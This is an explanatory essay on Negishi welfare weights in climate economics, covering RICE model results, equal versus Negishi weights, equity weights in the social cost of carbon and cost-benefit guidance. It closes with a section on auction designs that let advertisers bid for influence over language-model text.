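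Anthoff and colleagues' formula and the text of their 2021 version give fast-growing countries a lower discount rate, as in the table. In the abstract, however, they write that the weights discount future consumption more in countries with high growth, and they kept this wording when the article appeared in a journal as Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling (2026), *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates*.

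### Why a uniform carbon price is then inefficient

The solution with changing weights is efficient for people who have the altered time preferences, but not for people with the preferences the modeller started from. Anthoff and colleagues show this with Harold Hotelling's 1931 argument about mines and oil wells. If the world can emit only a fixed total amount of carbon, a country gains from moving a ton of emissions between this year and next unless its carbon price rises at exactly its own discount rate.

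Suppose carbon costs $100 a ton everywhere this year and $106 next year, which is the 6 percent growth from the last row of the table. If India emits one more ton now and one less next year, it gains $100 of output now and gives up $106 next year. At its actual discount rate of 8 percent, that loss is worth $98.15 today, so India is $1.85 better off. The United States can do the reverse, giving up $100 now and gaining $106 next year. At its 5 percent rate, that gain is worth $100.95 today, so it is $0.95 better off. World emissions stay the same in both years, so the trade does not affect the climate and nobody else loses.

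The exchange works like a loan in tons of carbon. India emits more now and less later, and the United States does the reverse. This helps only because limits on ordinary lending have left the two countries with different discount rates. If capital flowed freely, the rates would be equal, and one carbon price would be efficient. The argument determines how fast each country's carbon price should rise, but not how much of the total each country may emit, which Anthoff and colleagues treat as a separate question.

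Anthoff and colleagues estimate the size of the effect from actual growth. Since 1980, consumption per head has grown about 3 percentage points a year faster in India than in the United States. With η = 1.5, roughly the average value chosen by experts on climate policy, the efficient carbon price would have grown 4.5 points a year faster in India. With the lower values of η from happiness surveys, 1.19 to 1.34, the difference would still be 3.6 to 4 points. They expect India's lead in consumption growth to shrink, and suggest it will be at least 1 point a year over the coming decades. With η = 1.5, India's carbon price would then grow 1.5 points a year faster. Over 50 years this compounds to a factor of about 2.1, so if the two prices are to be equal in 2070, when both countries stop emitting, India's price would have to begin at less than half the American one.

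The estimate depends on everyone having the same preferences, because Anthoff and colleagues use one ρ and one η for all countries and infer different discount rates from different growth rates. But a country may grow fast because its people are patient and save a lot, and then its discount rate could be close to other countries' rates. Economists also disagree about whether the return on capital differs much between rich and poor countries. Anthoff and colleagues take no position on why capital doesn't flow more freely, and list explanations from the risk of default to poor local credit markets. They concede that changing weights would be justified if time preferences happened to differ between countries in exactly the way the formula requires, but write that it "puts the cart before the horse" to assume such differences in order to get a uniform price.

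In 1996, Nordhaus and Yang justified the solution as a competitive equilibrium in a world where preferences or technology keep capital at home, for example because investors strongly prefer domestic assets. They acknowledged that if the limits on lending amount to rationing, the result may depart from the market equilibrium. Their rationale explains why Indians might be unable to borrow, but gives no reason to think that they care more about the future than Americans do, as the changing weights imply. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, which uses a later version of RICE, accepts that time-varying weights do not give an efficient solution.

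Going back to one weight per region would restore the original time preferences, but carbon prices would again differ across regions, as they did before Nordhaus and Yang changed the weights. Dropping the limits on lending would allow a single carbon price with the original preferences, but it would also allow the huge loans that the limits were meant to prevent.

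## Should climate policy be chosen with Negishi weights, and how much do they change the answer?

A planner who uses Negishi weights to set a carbon price treats a dollar of climate damage in Africa the same as a dollar of damage in the United States. Economists disagree about whether governments should act on such a price. The effect of the choice of weights depends mainly on where the damage falls and on whether poor countries may have lower carbon prices than rich ones.

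### Stanton's case against the weights

Stanton argues that the models apply diminishing marginal utility selectively. They give future losses less weight because future people will be richer. The 2010 version of RICE sets η at 1.5. If consumption per head grows by 2 percent a year for a century, people will be about seven times as rich, and an extra dollar will add about a twentieth as much to their utility. The planner is therefore reluctant to spend a dollar now to prevent a dollar of damage in a hundred years, even without pure time preference. The same utility function implies that an extra dollar in 2025 adds about 70 times as much utility in Africa as in the United States, but the Negishi weights cancel this difference.

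RICE-2010 explicitly multiplies every region's weight by a common factor that falls as the world grows richer. Without this factor, the weights would cancel diminishing marginal utility between periods as well as between regions. The factor restores the discount on future dollars, while a dollar still counts equally in rich and poor regions within each period.

A modeller can reply that trade-offs over time differ from trade-offs between regions. People move their own consumption between years by saving and borrowing, and the interest rate shows how they value the exchange. No market transfers money from Americans to Africans as a gift. A model that only simulates markets should include the first trade-off and leave out the second. I think this reply is adequate for a simulation, but it gives no reason why someone choosing a policy should value a dollar equally whoever receives it.

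Stanton places the Negishi weights in the history of welfare economics. Many economists around 1900 thought that utilities could be added up and that an extra dollar was worth more to the poor, so many of them favoured redistribution. In 1932, Lionel Robbins argued that there was no scientific way to compare different people's satisfaction, and most economists gave up adding utilities and turned to Pareto efficiency. Climate models add utilities again and assume that marginal utility falls, which brings back the case for redistribution that Robbins had tried to remove from economics, but the Negishi weights then suppress it.

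Stanton's other main complaint is about disclosure. Modellers usually explain the weights as a way of equalising the "shadow price of capital" between regions, which few ministers or campaigners would recognise as a statement about whose welfare counts. Stanton thinks it extremely likely that many users of the results, if not most, don't know that the "optimal" policy depends on the weights. She has no survey to show this, but the technical language makes it plausible. According to the economist Simon Lang's *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, Joshua Abbott and Eli Fenichel made a similar criticism in a 2014 paper whose title calls for "Negishi welfare weights without apology", so it is evidently possible to want modellers to be more open about the weights without wanting them to stop using them.

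### Is the maximisation only an algorithm?

Nordhaus has defended Negishi weighting by limiting what he claims for it. In a 2013 handbook chapter quoted by Lang, he wrote that if the distribution of endowments is ethically unacceptable, then the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties". On this reading, the weighted sum is only a way to find a market equilibrium. In the manual for the 2013 version of DICE, Nordhaus and Paul Sztorc similarly denied that their solution represents a world planner allocating resources in the best way.

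This is a fair description of Negishi's theorem, but it doesn't quite fit the way climate economists use the models. No existing market charges every country the full global damage from a ton of carbon. The Negishi solution adds that charge to a simulated market, so it describes a policy that somebody would have to introduce. Economists call the resulting carbon price "optimal", and governments read it as advice. Lang points out that a modeller can draw policy advice from weights chosen to match a market only with a separate moral argument for those weights. Under Nordhaus's own condition, anyone who thinks the present distribution of world income is unjust would find that argument hard to make.

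If countries could pay each other any amounts, many allocations would be efficient. Leslie Shiell showed in 2003 that the Negishi solution is the only one of these in which no country pays another. A government that wants an efficient climate policy and wants to leave world inequality to other policies has a reason to start with the Negishi solution.

### Ruling out transfers without changing the weights

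Another defence of Negishi weights is that rich countries will never agree to the transfers that equal weights recommend. Lang answers that this confuses the social welfare function, which describes which outcomes are better, with the constraints, which describe which outcomes are possible. If large transfers are impossible, the modeller can forbid them and still count everyone's utility equally. DeLong makes the same point in his comment on Stanton for Equitable Growth, arguing that even if redistribution will never happen, policies should be judged by giving equal weight to their effects on each person's utility.

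A small example based on Lang's one-period model shows the difference. North and South have equal populations, and people in North are three times as rich. Utility is logarithmic, so an extra dollar adds three times as much utility in South as in North, and climate policy changes incomes too little to alter that ratio. Each ton of emissions avoided saves North $30 of damage and South $20. For every dollar on the carbon price, North cuts three tons and South cuts one, because North's economy is three times as large. The two regions cannot transfer money to each other.

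With Negishi weights, the planner adds the $30 that avoiding a ton of emissions saves North to the $20 it saves South, and sets a price of $50 in both regions. With equal weights, the planner gives South's dollars three times the weight of North's, so avoiding a ton is worth 30 + 3 × 20 = 90 in North's dollars. North then cuts emissions until the last ton costs $90, and South stops at $30, because a dollar spent there reduces utility three times as much. If both regions must have the same price, the best one is $60. Raising it by a dollar makes them cut four more tons, which are worth 4 × 90 = 360. The cuts cost North $180 and South $60, which is also 360 once South's dollars are tripled.

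| | Negishi weights | Equal weights, one price | Equal weights, separate prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in North | $50 | $60 | $90 |
| Carbon price in South | $50 | $60 | $30 |
| Tons cut | 200 | 240 | 300 |
| North's net gain | $2,250 | $1,800 | −$3,150 |
| South's net gain | $2,750 | $3,000 | $5,550 |

Each region's net gain is the damage it avoids minus what it spends on cutting emissions. Negishi weights give the largest total gain in dollars, but separate prices give the largest total in utility. With separate prices, South gains fewer extra dollars than North loses, but each dollar counts three times as much in South.

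With separate prices, North spends $90 to cut a ton that South could cut for $30. Both would be $30 better off if North paid South $60 to cut one more ton and cut one ton less itself, but the example forbids transfers. Lang shows that without transfers, every efficient outcome except the Negishi solution has different carbon prices in different countries. He calls the separate prices "welfare-cost-effective", meaning that they cut a given amount of emissions with the smallest loss of utility instead of the lowest cost in dollars.

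The single price of $60 is harder to defend, because both regions would gain if they cut emissions somewhat less. If North cut three fewer tons and South two fewer, North would save about $180 and suffer $150 more damage, while South would save about $120 and suffer $100 more. The equal-weights planner chooses $60 only when it must set the same price in both regions. Lang doubts that this rule is realistic, because carbon prices vary widely between countries. He includes the case to compare the two sets of weights using the same policy instrument.

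Separate prices have practical problems too. Factories might move to countries with low carbon prices, though Lang thinks border charges on imports and binding national limits could prevent this. In the example, North also ends up $3,150 worse off than with no climate policy. A rich country that refuses to send money abroad might also refuse to bear a cost of the same size for the benefit of people abroad. As evidence that it might accept the cost, Lang cites the Paris Agreement, which calls for developed countries to take the lead, and the United Nations climate convention, which refers to "common but differentiated responsibilities". These are political commitments to some burden-sharing, but they don't show that rich countries would accept carbon prices as far apart as equal weights imply.

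Stanton questions whether transfers are infeasible. Rich countries already give poor ones grants, cheap loans and debt relief on a modest scale. She finds it odd that climate modellers treat current politics as a fixed limit when they often recommend emission cuts that would require technology nobody has yet. In an earlier draft that allowed international transfers, Lang found that optimal emission cuts increase considerably if the money pays for projects in developing countries.

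### Can efficiency be separated from equity?

The second welfare theorem suggests using carbon prices to deal with the climate and lump-sum transfers to deal with inequality. This argument has the same weakness as Ng's version, which is that nobody is making the transfers.

Shiell also argues that the efficient amount of abatement (cuts in emissions) depends on how income is distributed, because richer people will usually pay more to avoid the same harm. Suppose people in South would pay $20 per ton of abatement to protect their health and coast. If a transfer made them as rich as people in North, they might pay $40. Unless North's willingness to pay fell by as much, the efficient carbon price would rise everywhere. The abatement in the Negishi solution is therefore efficient only for the present distribution of income, and a government that planned to add transfers later would need to recalculate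 it.

Shiell's objection is strongest when the damage is illness, early deaths or lost landscapes, whose value in dollars depends on the income of the people affected. In the two-region example, by contrast, damage is a loss of goods worth a fixed number of dollars, so moving money between the regions would leave the efficient total at 200 tons. Lang's one-period model also assumes that damage has a fixed dollar value.

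Efficiency doesn't determine who should pay for abatement, even when the amount is fixed. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026), in *Coase Meets Negishi*, connect the weights to property rights over the atmosphere. If countries have a right to pollute, those who benefit from cuts should pay for them. If countries have a right to an undamaged climate, polluters should compensate the victims. Each rule leads to a different efficient outcome with its own welfare weights, and the outcomes differ only in how countries share the costs of abatement and damage.

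Lang and colleagues show that the Negishi weights implicitly reflect a mixture of the two rights. Under them, a country cuts its emissions without being paid, as if it had no right to pollute, but doesn't compensate others for the damage from its remaining emissions, as if it did have that right. So a modeller who uses Negishi weights to keep inequality out of climate policy still takes a position on who owes what. The other outcomes involve international payments, which they suggest could define the climate finance and "loss and damage" payments that negotiators already discuss.

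### When would equal weights lower the carbon price?

Lang proves that equal weights can lead to either stricter or weaker climate policy than Negishi weights, even though they give more influence to poor countries, which are often more vulnerable to climate change. Suppose, in the two-region example, that each ton avoided saves North $45 and South only $5. The Negishi price is still $50, but the best single price with equal weights falls to $40, because people in South gain little from the cuts and lose more utility than people in North for every dollar they spend on them.

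Lang compares the single world carbon price each region would choose if it considered only its own interests. When the price rises, each region benefits from everyone's extra cuts but pays only for its own. North would choose $40 and South $80 in the original example, while North would choose $60 and South $20 in the reversed one. With a single price, equal weights lead to a higher carbon price than Negishi weights exactly when the poorer region would choose a higher price than the richer one.

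Equal weights therefore raise the price most when the poor region suffers a lot of damage for the size of its economy and has few cheap cuts to make, so that a higher price mostly costs other countries money. Lang calculates the effect for a South with 3.7 times the population of the North and incomes 3.2 times lower, which roughly matches the data for 2023. With η = 1.5, the equal-weights price ranges from 36 percent below the Negishi price to 57 percent above it as he halves or doubles these two features relative to the North's. The two prices are equal when damage per dollar of output and the difficulty of cutting are the same in both regions, however unequal the incomes.

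The difference also depends on timing, because countries pay for cuts now and avoid damage later. If the South's population grows by 2 percent a year for fifty years and the North's doesn't grow, the equal-weights price goes from equal to the Negishi price to 29 percent above it, because more people live in the South when the damage arrives. Faster growth of income per head in the South usually has the opposite effect, because people there are richer when the damage arrives. If damage per dollar of output is also twice as high in the South, the equal-weights price is 44 percent above the Negishi price when incomes grow by 2 percent a year in both regions, but only 18 percent above it when incomes in the South grow by 4 percent.

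When carbon prices are allowed to differ between countries, equal weights lead to larger total cuts in a wider range of cases. The rich region cuts more than with Negishi weights and the poor region cuts less, so the total rises if the rich region's increase is larger than the poor region's decrease. In the reversed example, North's price is $60 and South's is $20, and together they cut 200 tons, the same as with Negishi weights.

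### A vote weighted by money

Lang proves that, under certain conditions, the Negishi price is the average of the nations' preferred prices, weighted by the size of their economies. The equal-weights price is roughly their average weighted by population. In the original example, North has three quarters of the world's output, so the output-weighted average is three quarters of $40 plus one quarter of $80, or $50. The two populations are equal, so the population-weighted average is $60.

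Lang describes the two results as "one dollar, one vote" and "one person, one vote". He assumes nothing about perception, unlike Argenziano and Gilboa, who used the first slogan for markets in general. He does assume that each extra ton avoided is worth the same amount and that larger economies have proportionally more cheap cuts available. The population result also requires logarithmic utility.

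Without the assumption about cheap cuts, the formulas in Lang's model weight each nation's preferred price by its share of the extra cuts that a higher price would produce. A country with a large, carbon-intensive industry would then have more influence on the Negishi price than its income suggests. Something like this seems to happen in RICE, where the Negishi price for 2025 is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. Nine of the twelve regions, including all the rich ones, would choose a higher price, about $40 on average. Only China, Russia and Eurasia (a group of former Soviet countries) would choose a lower one. If the weights were proportional to output, those three regions would have to make up around half the world economy to bring the average down to $25.

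### What happens in RICE

Lang measures the effect with the 2010 version of RICE, which has twelve regions and runs from 2005 to 2595. He keeps each region's saving rate fixed and allows no transfers. He compares the Negishi solution with two equal-weights solutions, one with a single world carbon price and one with a separate price for each region. He runs the comparison with both Nordhaus's pure rate of time preference, 1.5 percent a year, and Stern's, 0.1 percent.

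| Time preference | Weights and prices | Carbon price in 2025, per ton of CO₂ | Emissions compared with Negishi | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Negishi | $25 | | 3.00°C |
| 1.5% | Equal, one price | $29 | 5% lower | 2.93°C |
| 1.5% | Equal, separate prices | $5 to $338 | 21% lower | 2.60°C |
| 0.1% | Negishi | $100 | | 1.84°C |
| 0.1% | Equal, one price | $121 | 13% lower | 1.73°C |
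| 0.1% | Equal, separate prices | $23 to over $600 | 27% lower | 1.59°C |

With a single carbon price, equal weights raise the 2025 price by about 15 percent at Nordhaus's discount rate and 21 percent at Stern's. Moving from Nordhaus's rate to Stern's quadruples the price under either set of weights. Equal weights matter more with separate prices, lowering peak warming by 0.4°C at Nordhaus's rate, but moving to Stern's rate lowers it by more than a degree. Someone who wants a stricter or looser climate policy has more reason to argue about discounting than about regional weights.

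The weights matter much more for who pays. The table below shows selected regions at the 1.5 percent rate. The middle column gives the single world price that would be best for each region, and the last column gives the region's own price in the equal-weights solution with separate prices.

| Region | World price it would choose for 2025 | Its own price with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $30 | $338 |
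| Japan | $35 | $232 |
| European Union | $63 | $199 |
| Russia | $7 | $78 |
| China | $13 | $32 |
| India | $29 | $10 |
| Africa | $64 | $5 |

The American price is almost 70 times the African one because the planner sets each region's price in inverse proportion to its marginal utility of consumption. In the Negishi solution, the planner instead uses this ratio as a welfare weight, so an American's utility counts about 70 times as much as an African's.

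With separate prices, the three poorest regions emit more than in the Negishi solution, but the other regions emit so much less that total emissions fall. Rich regions lose overall because they pay for the extra cuts early on, though every region consumes more after 2150 because there is less climate damage. These changes have little effect on world inequality. Lang notes that consumption per head shifts only slightly in every region compared with the gaps between regions.

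The higher single price, by contrast, is due almost entirely to Africa. In RICE, Africa suffers the most damage relative to the size of its economy and has the fastest-growing population, and its own cuts become expensive quickly, so a higher world price costs it relatively little. When Lang leaves Africa out of the equal-weights sum, the carbon price becomes nearly identical to the Negishi price and peak warming returns to 3.00°C. Peak warming also returns to 3.00°C when he keeps Africa in the sum but gives it the same damage from higher temperatures as the United States.

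The result that equal weights raise the single carbon price therefore depends heavily on one region's estimated damage in a 2010 model. Lang cites several studies that find poorer countries suffer disproportionately from warming, so the direction of the result is plausible, but a new damage estimate could change a figure like 15 percent a lot. He acknowledges that other models might give different answers and that his simulations leave out uncertainty about the climate and the economy.

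Not every rich region prefers weak climate policy. The European Union would choose almost the same world price as Africa, because its emissions cuts, like Africa's, become expensive quickly and a higher world price leads other regions to make most of the cuts. Russia and Eurasia lose most from the higher single price, since they have relatively little damage to avoid and many cheap cuts to make.

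### Inequality inside the regions

RICE treats everyone within a region as equally rich, so even with equal weights it doesn't distinguish a Nigerian banker from a farm worker in Chad. In 2015, Francis Dennig and colleagues published a version called NICE, which uses World Bank income data to represent inequality within each region. Modellers can use it to compare damage that falls in proportion to income with damage that falls mainly on the poor. Dennig and colleagues concluded that this distribution could matter as much for the carbon price as the dispute between Nordhaus and Stern over discounting. If so, it could matter much more than the choice between Negishi and equal weights in a model with one average person for each of twelve regions. Lang's formula also suggests that dividing the world more finely would widen the gap between the Negishi and equal-weight results, because greater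 inequality enlarges the difference in whichever direction it already goes.

Mark Budolfson and colleagues proposed in 2021 that negotiators could use the equal-weights solution without transfers as a benchmark for national pledges to cut emissions. They found that it was better for poor countries than cutting emissions wherever that costs the fewest dollars, and that it led to lower peak warming. Poor countries bear less of the cost, so the planner cuts total emissions further. Lang's solution with separate prices shows the same pattern.

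### What modellers could do instead

The mildest of Stanton's four remedies is to keep the weights and explain what they do. Another is to drop them and let the model transfer income, which she thinks could influence governments in poorer countries. She recommends publishing results with and without the weights side by side. Lang's solutions make dropping the weights more practical than it was when Stanton wrote, because a modeller can now do so without recommending that the world equalise incomes.

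Stanton's third remedy is to maximise total income in dollars and abandon diminishing marginal utility. This would be consistent, but it would also remove the part of the discount rate that reflects future people being richer. With a time preference of 1.5 percent, η = 1.5 and growth of 2 percent, the discount rate would fall from 4.5 to 1.5 percent. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now would then be worth about $226,000 today instead of $12,000. Modellers who wanted to match market interest rates would probably raise the time preference to compensate, which would again give the distant future little weight.

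The last remedy is to use models that evaluate a given policy without searching for the best one. PAGE, the model behind the Stern Review, works this way. It can assume logarithmic utility without recommending huge transfers, because it doesn't maximise anything. Its users can also add weights that favour poor regions and see how the estimated damage changes. But somebody else must propose the policies to compare.

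I think the equal-weights solution with explicit limits on transfers is the better starting point for choosing a policy. It makes the political assumptions visible, so a government that believes larger transfers are possible can change the limit and recalculate. A government can still choose the Negishi solution, but it should have to defend counting an American's utility about 70 times as much as an African's, or explain why someone else should deal with how the costs are distributed.

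## Does adding up what people would pay apply the same weights?

A government applies Negishi weights when it values a project by adding up how much each person would pay for it. It doesn't need to build a climate model or search for an equilibrium.

### From willingness to pay to a weighted sum

Suppose a new park raises person i's utility by a small amount Δuᵢ. Giving up a dollar costs this person λᵢ units of utility, where λᵢ is their marginal utility of income. The most they would pay for the park is therefore

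willingness to pay of person i = Δuᵢ / λᵢ.

Over everyone, this adds up to

(1/λ₁)Δu₁ + (1/λ₂)Δu₂ + … + (1/λₙ)Δuₙ,

which is a sum of utility gains with Negishi's weights. If the park adds 0.002 units of utility for a woman with an income of $100,000 and the same for a man with $20,000, and both have logarithmic utility, she would pay $200 and he would pay $40. Counting their dollars equally means counting her gain five times as heavily as his.

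The derivation uses people's marginal utilities at their actual incomes and prices, so it doesn't assume a competitive market. In an economy with monopolies or pollution, the weights reflect the actual distribution, not the one an ideal market would produce. As in Negishi's theorem, changing the units of someone's utility doesn't change the result.

The formula is exact only for very small changes, because each dollar a person pays makes their remaining dollars more valuable to them. Suppose a clinic can treat only one of two patients, both with logarithmic utility. The poorer has $10,000 and would gain 1 unit of utility from treatment, as much as from multiplying his income by 2.7. The richer has $100,000 and would gain 0.08 units, as much as from an income rise of about 8 percent.

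| | Poorer patient | Richer patient |
|---|---|---|
| Utility gain times fixed Negishi weight | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Most the patient would pay for treatment | $6,321 | $7,688 |
| Least the patient would accept to go without | $17,183 | $8,329 |

With fixed weights, treating the poorer patient is worth more. Willingness to pay favours the richer patient, because the poorer one can't pay more than he has and each dollar he gives up hurts more than the last. Asking how much each would accept to go without treatment puts the poorer patient far ahead again. For a gain of 0.01 units, the poorer patient's figures would be $100 with fixed weights, $99.50 for willingness to pay and $100.50 for willingness to accept, so the choice of method would hardly matter.

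### Adding up dollars in benefit-cost analysis

Bressler and Heal (2022) show in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* that benefit-cost analysis in unadjusted dollars amounts to maximising a Negishi-weighted social welfare function. Each person's Negishi weight cancels their marginal utility, which leaves a plain sum of dollars.

Bressler and Heal infer that the welfare function behind this sum is everyone's consumption added together, with later years discounted. That is right if the analyst recalculates the weights at every level of consumption. If the weights are fixed, marginal utility still diminishes in the planner's sum, so large transfers lower it even though total dollars stay the same.

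Economists usually defend adding up dollars with the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay anything. Bressler and Heal cite a 1984 result by Robin Boadway and Neil Bruce, who showed that paying the compensation can change prices, so a policy may pass even though no actual payments would leave everyone better off. Other defenders expect winners and losers to alternate over many policies, so that everyone gains in the end. Critics reply that the rich will win more often than chance would suggest, because their gains are worth more dollars.

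### Whose deaths count for more

The weights are most visible when a policy affects the risk of death. Bressler and Heal report that an American with an average income would pay about $1,100 to reduce the risk of dying by one in 10,000. Ten thousand such people would together pay $11 million to prevent one expected death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. This value is usually higher for richer people, and if it rises in proportion to income, preventing one death in a suburb is worth as much as preventing ten in a neighbourhood with a tenth of the income.

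The differences between countries are much larger. Belgium's output per head is 89 times that of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so on the same assumption 89 Congolese deaths count as much as one Belgian death. In 1995, a draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, valued deaths in developed countries at ten times those in developing countries. India's environment minister called this "absurd and discriminatory", and the government-negotiated summary implicitly rejected the approach.

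A serious argument for using people's own valuations, which Bressler and Heal take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that ignoring them can make people worse off by their own standards. A safety rule that makes cars more expensive does this if the buyers would rather have spent the money on something else. Similarly, if an aid organisation valued traffic deaths in the Congo at the German figure, it would build hardly any roads there, and the Congolese would lose roads that they consider worth the risk.

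The argument holds only if the people who benefit also bear the costs. An organisation that can improve health anywhere in the world should not favour rich countries on the grounds that people there would pay more for safety. Climate change is similar, because people who burn fuel in the United States get the energy while most of the resulting deaths occur elsewhere. Taxes and transfers, the usual answer to concerns about distribution, don't help here because there is no world government to collect the taxes. Bressler and Heal compare emissions to dumping toxic waste abroad without payment, which is worse than paying to dump it because a country that is offered money can refuse.

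American regulators avoid the problem only for deaths, because they use one value of a statistical life for the whole population but count all other costs and benefits in ordinary dollars. Suppose pollution from a factory would kill people in a poor community whose residents value a statistical life at $5 million, and the factory's other net benefits are $7 million per death. The factory passes a cost-benefit test at the community's own value but fails at the national average of $11 million. Bressler and Heal prefer a single value to individual valuations, but they think it still treats safety inconsistently with other goods. It values poor people's safety at the national average but their food and housing at what they themselves would pay, so safety looks too valuable by comparison.

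Their preferred approach multiplies every benefit and cost to a person who consumes c by

(consumption of a reference person / c)^η.

Climate economists call these factors equity weights. They apply to dollars and correspond to equal weights on utility. If the value of a statistical life is proportional to income raised to the power η, the weights cancel the effect of income and every death counts the same.

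Whether they cancel depends on two numbers that economists estimate separately. Bressler and Heal note that studies commonly assume the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income (a power of 1). With η = 1.4, a value that American guidelines suggested in 2023, a Congolese death would then count about six times as much as a Belgian one. That would mean staying alive adds six times as much utility for the Congolese person. This is hard to believe, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong. Bressler and Heal consider η empirically verifiable, but Hammitt's objection that choices don't reveal how fast marginal utility falls applies to their claim too. Equity weights also require the analyst to know the income of everyone affected, unlike a single value for all deaths.

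### The social cost of carbon with and without equity weights

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in money, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set it at $190 a ton in December 2023, without equity weights. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) calculated it with equity weights in *Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon*. They used GIVE, one of the three models behind the EPA's figure, and took the median American income as the reference. With η = 1.4, the result was $400 a ton at a pure rate of time preference of 1.5 percent a year, and more than $1,300 at 0.1 percent.

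To isolate the effect of the weights, Prest and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted estimates that used the same time preference and η in the discount rate. The weights multiplied the social cost of carbon by nearly 8 at η = 1.4, by roughly 4 to 10 for values between 1 and 1.5, and by more than 25 at η = 2. The increase is large because the median American is richer than about 90 percent of the world's population, so damage in most countries gets a weight above one. Damage in a country with a third of American income gets a weight of 4.7.

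The figure also depends on the reference income. If Prest and colleagues had set it at a third of the median American income, every weight would be 4.7 times smaller, and $1,300 would become about $280. The result of a full benefit-cost analysis would not change, because the weights on the cost of cutting emissions would shrink by the same factor. An analyst who compares $1,300 with the unadjusted cost of a regulation in effect assumes that everyone who pays for it has the median American income.

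Equal weights raised the best single carbon price in RICE far less than the separate American price, because a single price makes poor countries pay too. The American price rose steeply, much as the social cost of carbon does when measured in American dollars.

Even estimates without equity weights often depart from Negishi weights. Most of these studies use income projections adjusted for purchasing power, because a euro's worth of francs buys more in the Congo than a euro does in Germany. Bressler and Heal give an example in which a policy brings Germany €1 million and costs the Congo €1.5 million in adjusted euros, a net loss. At market exchange rates the Congolese loss is €0.83 million, so the Germans could compensate the Congolese and still gain. The adjustment counts each euro of Congolese loss at market rates as about 1.8 euros. This moves the weights slightly towards equality but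 leaves out most of the difference in marginal utility.

Long before the new models, Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol reported in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change* (2009) that equity weights raise the estimates substantially and can even change their sign. Yet when Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters examined a database of 515 studies for *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (2026), they found equity weights in fewer than 5 percent of the papers from 2020 to 2025, a smaller share than in earlier years. They point out that the same literature relies on diminishing marginal utility when it discounts damage to richer future people. Stanton made the same complaint about RICE.

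Zito Guerriero and colleagues also warn that the social cost of carbon is valid only for small changes in emissions. Multiplying it by a large quantity of additional emissions understates the damage. The same problem arises in the clinic example, because a value calculated at today's consumption is inaccurate once the change is large enough to alter consumption.

### What governments tell their analysts to do

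The United States briefly allowed equity weights in regulatory analysis. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, revised Circular A-4, its guidance on benefit-cost analysis. According to Prest and colleagues, agencies could use weights based on η = 1.4 in either the main analysis or a supplement, but had to apply them to all costs and benefits. Prest and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that the government had never used such weights in a benefit-cost analysis.

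According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. That same month, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) instructed the budget office to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, which the office did in February. The White House list of budget office memoranda up to June 2026 shows no later change. American analysts are therefore back to counting ordinary dollars, apart from the uniform value for deaths. The 2003 version asks them to consider who gains and who loses, but Prest and colleagues say agencies often did this only in words.

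The British government has gone further. Before 2026, the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, already endorsed distributional weights for policies with large effects on different income groups, using an η estimated from happiness surveys. With η = 1.3, a pound for someone with half the reference income counts as about £2.46. The Treasury published a new edition in February 2026 (Dunton 2026, *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*), and Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed its "stronger steer" to use the weights where relevant.

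The Treasury has not always used the same η for different purposes. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets it at 1.0 for comparing present and future people, while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. With that value and the weights above, the value of an extra pound falls faster between poorer and richer people today than it does as people become richer over time. The Treasury published a review of its discount rate in 2026, so this figure may change. Germany goes furthest on climate, using equity weights for its official social cost of carbon.

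### Auctions for what an AI writes

Search companies sell advertising by auction, and researchers have designed similar auctions for text produced by language models. The bids are amounts of money, so the model's output in these auctions depends directly on a sum of willingness to pay.

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a token auction. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the auction, each advertiser submits a single number as its bid, and its own language model supplies a list of these probabilities. The auction combines the lists into one and draws the next token from it.

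For example, suppose one advertiser bids 3 and its model gives the word "Hawaii" a probability of 0.6, while another bids 1 and its model gives the same word 0.2. A bid-weighted average gives 0.5. This average is also the solution to a planner's problem with the bids as weights: it makes the total distance from the advertisers' lists as small as possible, when each distance is multiplied by the advertiser's bid. (The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.)

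An advertiser might try to pay less by bidding less than its true value. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of sixty years of work on such problems, states that, to prevent this, a higher bid must always move the result towards what the advertiser wants. The auction can then charge for each bit of influence at the lowest bid that would have won it, much as a second-price auction charges the winner the runner-up's bid. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* includes a proof-of-concept demonstration with a real language model.

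Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, point out some practical problems. An advertiser may pay for every token of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the auction for the next one, which would have been its name. It can also gain by misrepresenting its language model instead of its bid. Their alternative, MOSAIC, sells influence over the whole reply. It chooses the probabilities of possible replies to maximise

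expected total reward of the advertisers − τ × distance from the reference model.

The reference model is the one that would answer the user if there were no advertisers. The reward is the value of the reply to an advertiser, and τ (tau) is a number that the platform chooses. A higher τ keeps replies closer to the reference model. At the maximum, the probability of each reply is proportional to

its probability under the reference model × e^(total reward / τ).

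Suppose the reference model gives a plain reply 90 percent of the time and a reply that names a music school 10 percent of the time. The school is the only advertiser, and its reward for being named is 2. With τ = 1, the probability of naming the school rises from 10 to 45 percent. It would be 86 percent if the reward were 4, and 23 percent if the reward were still 2 but τ were 2.

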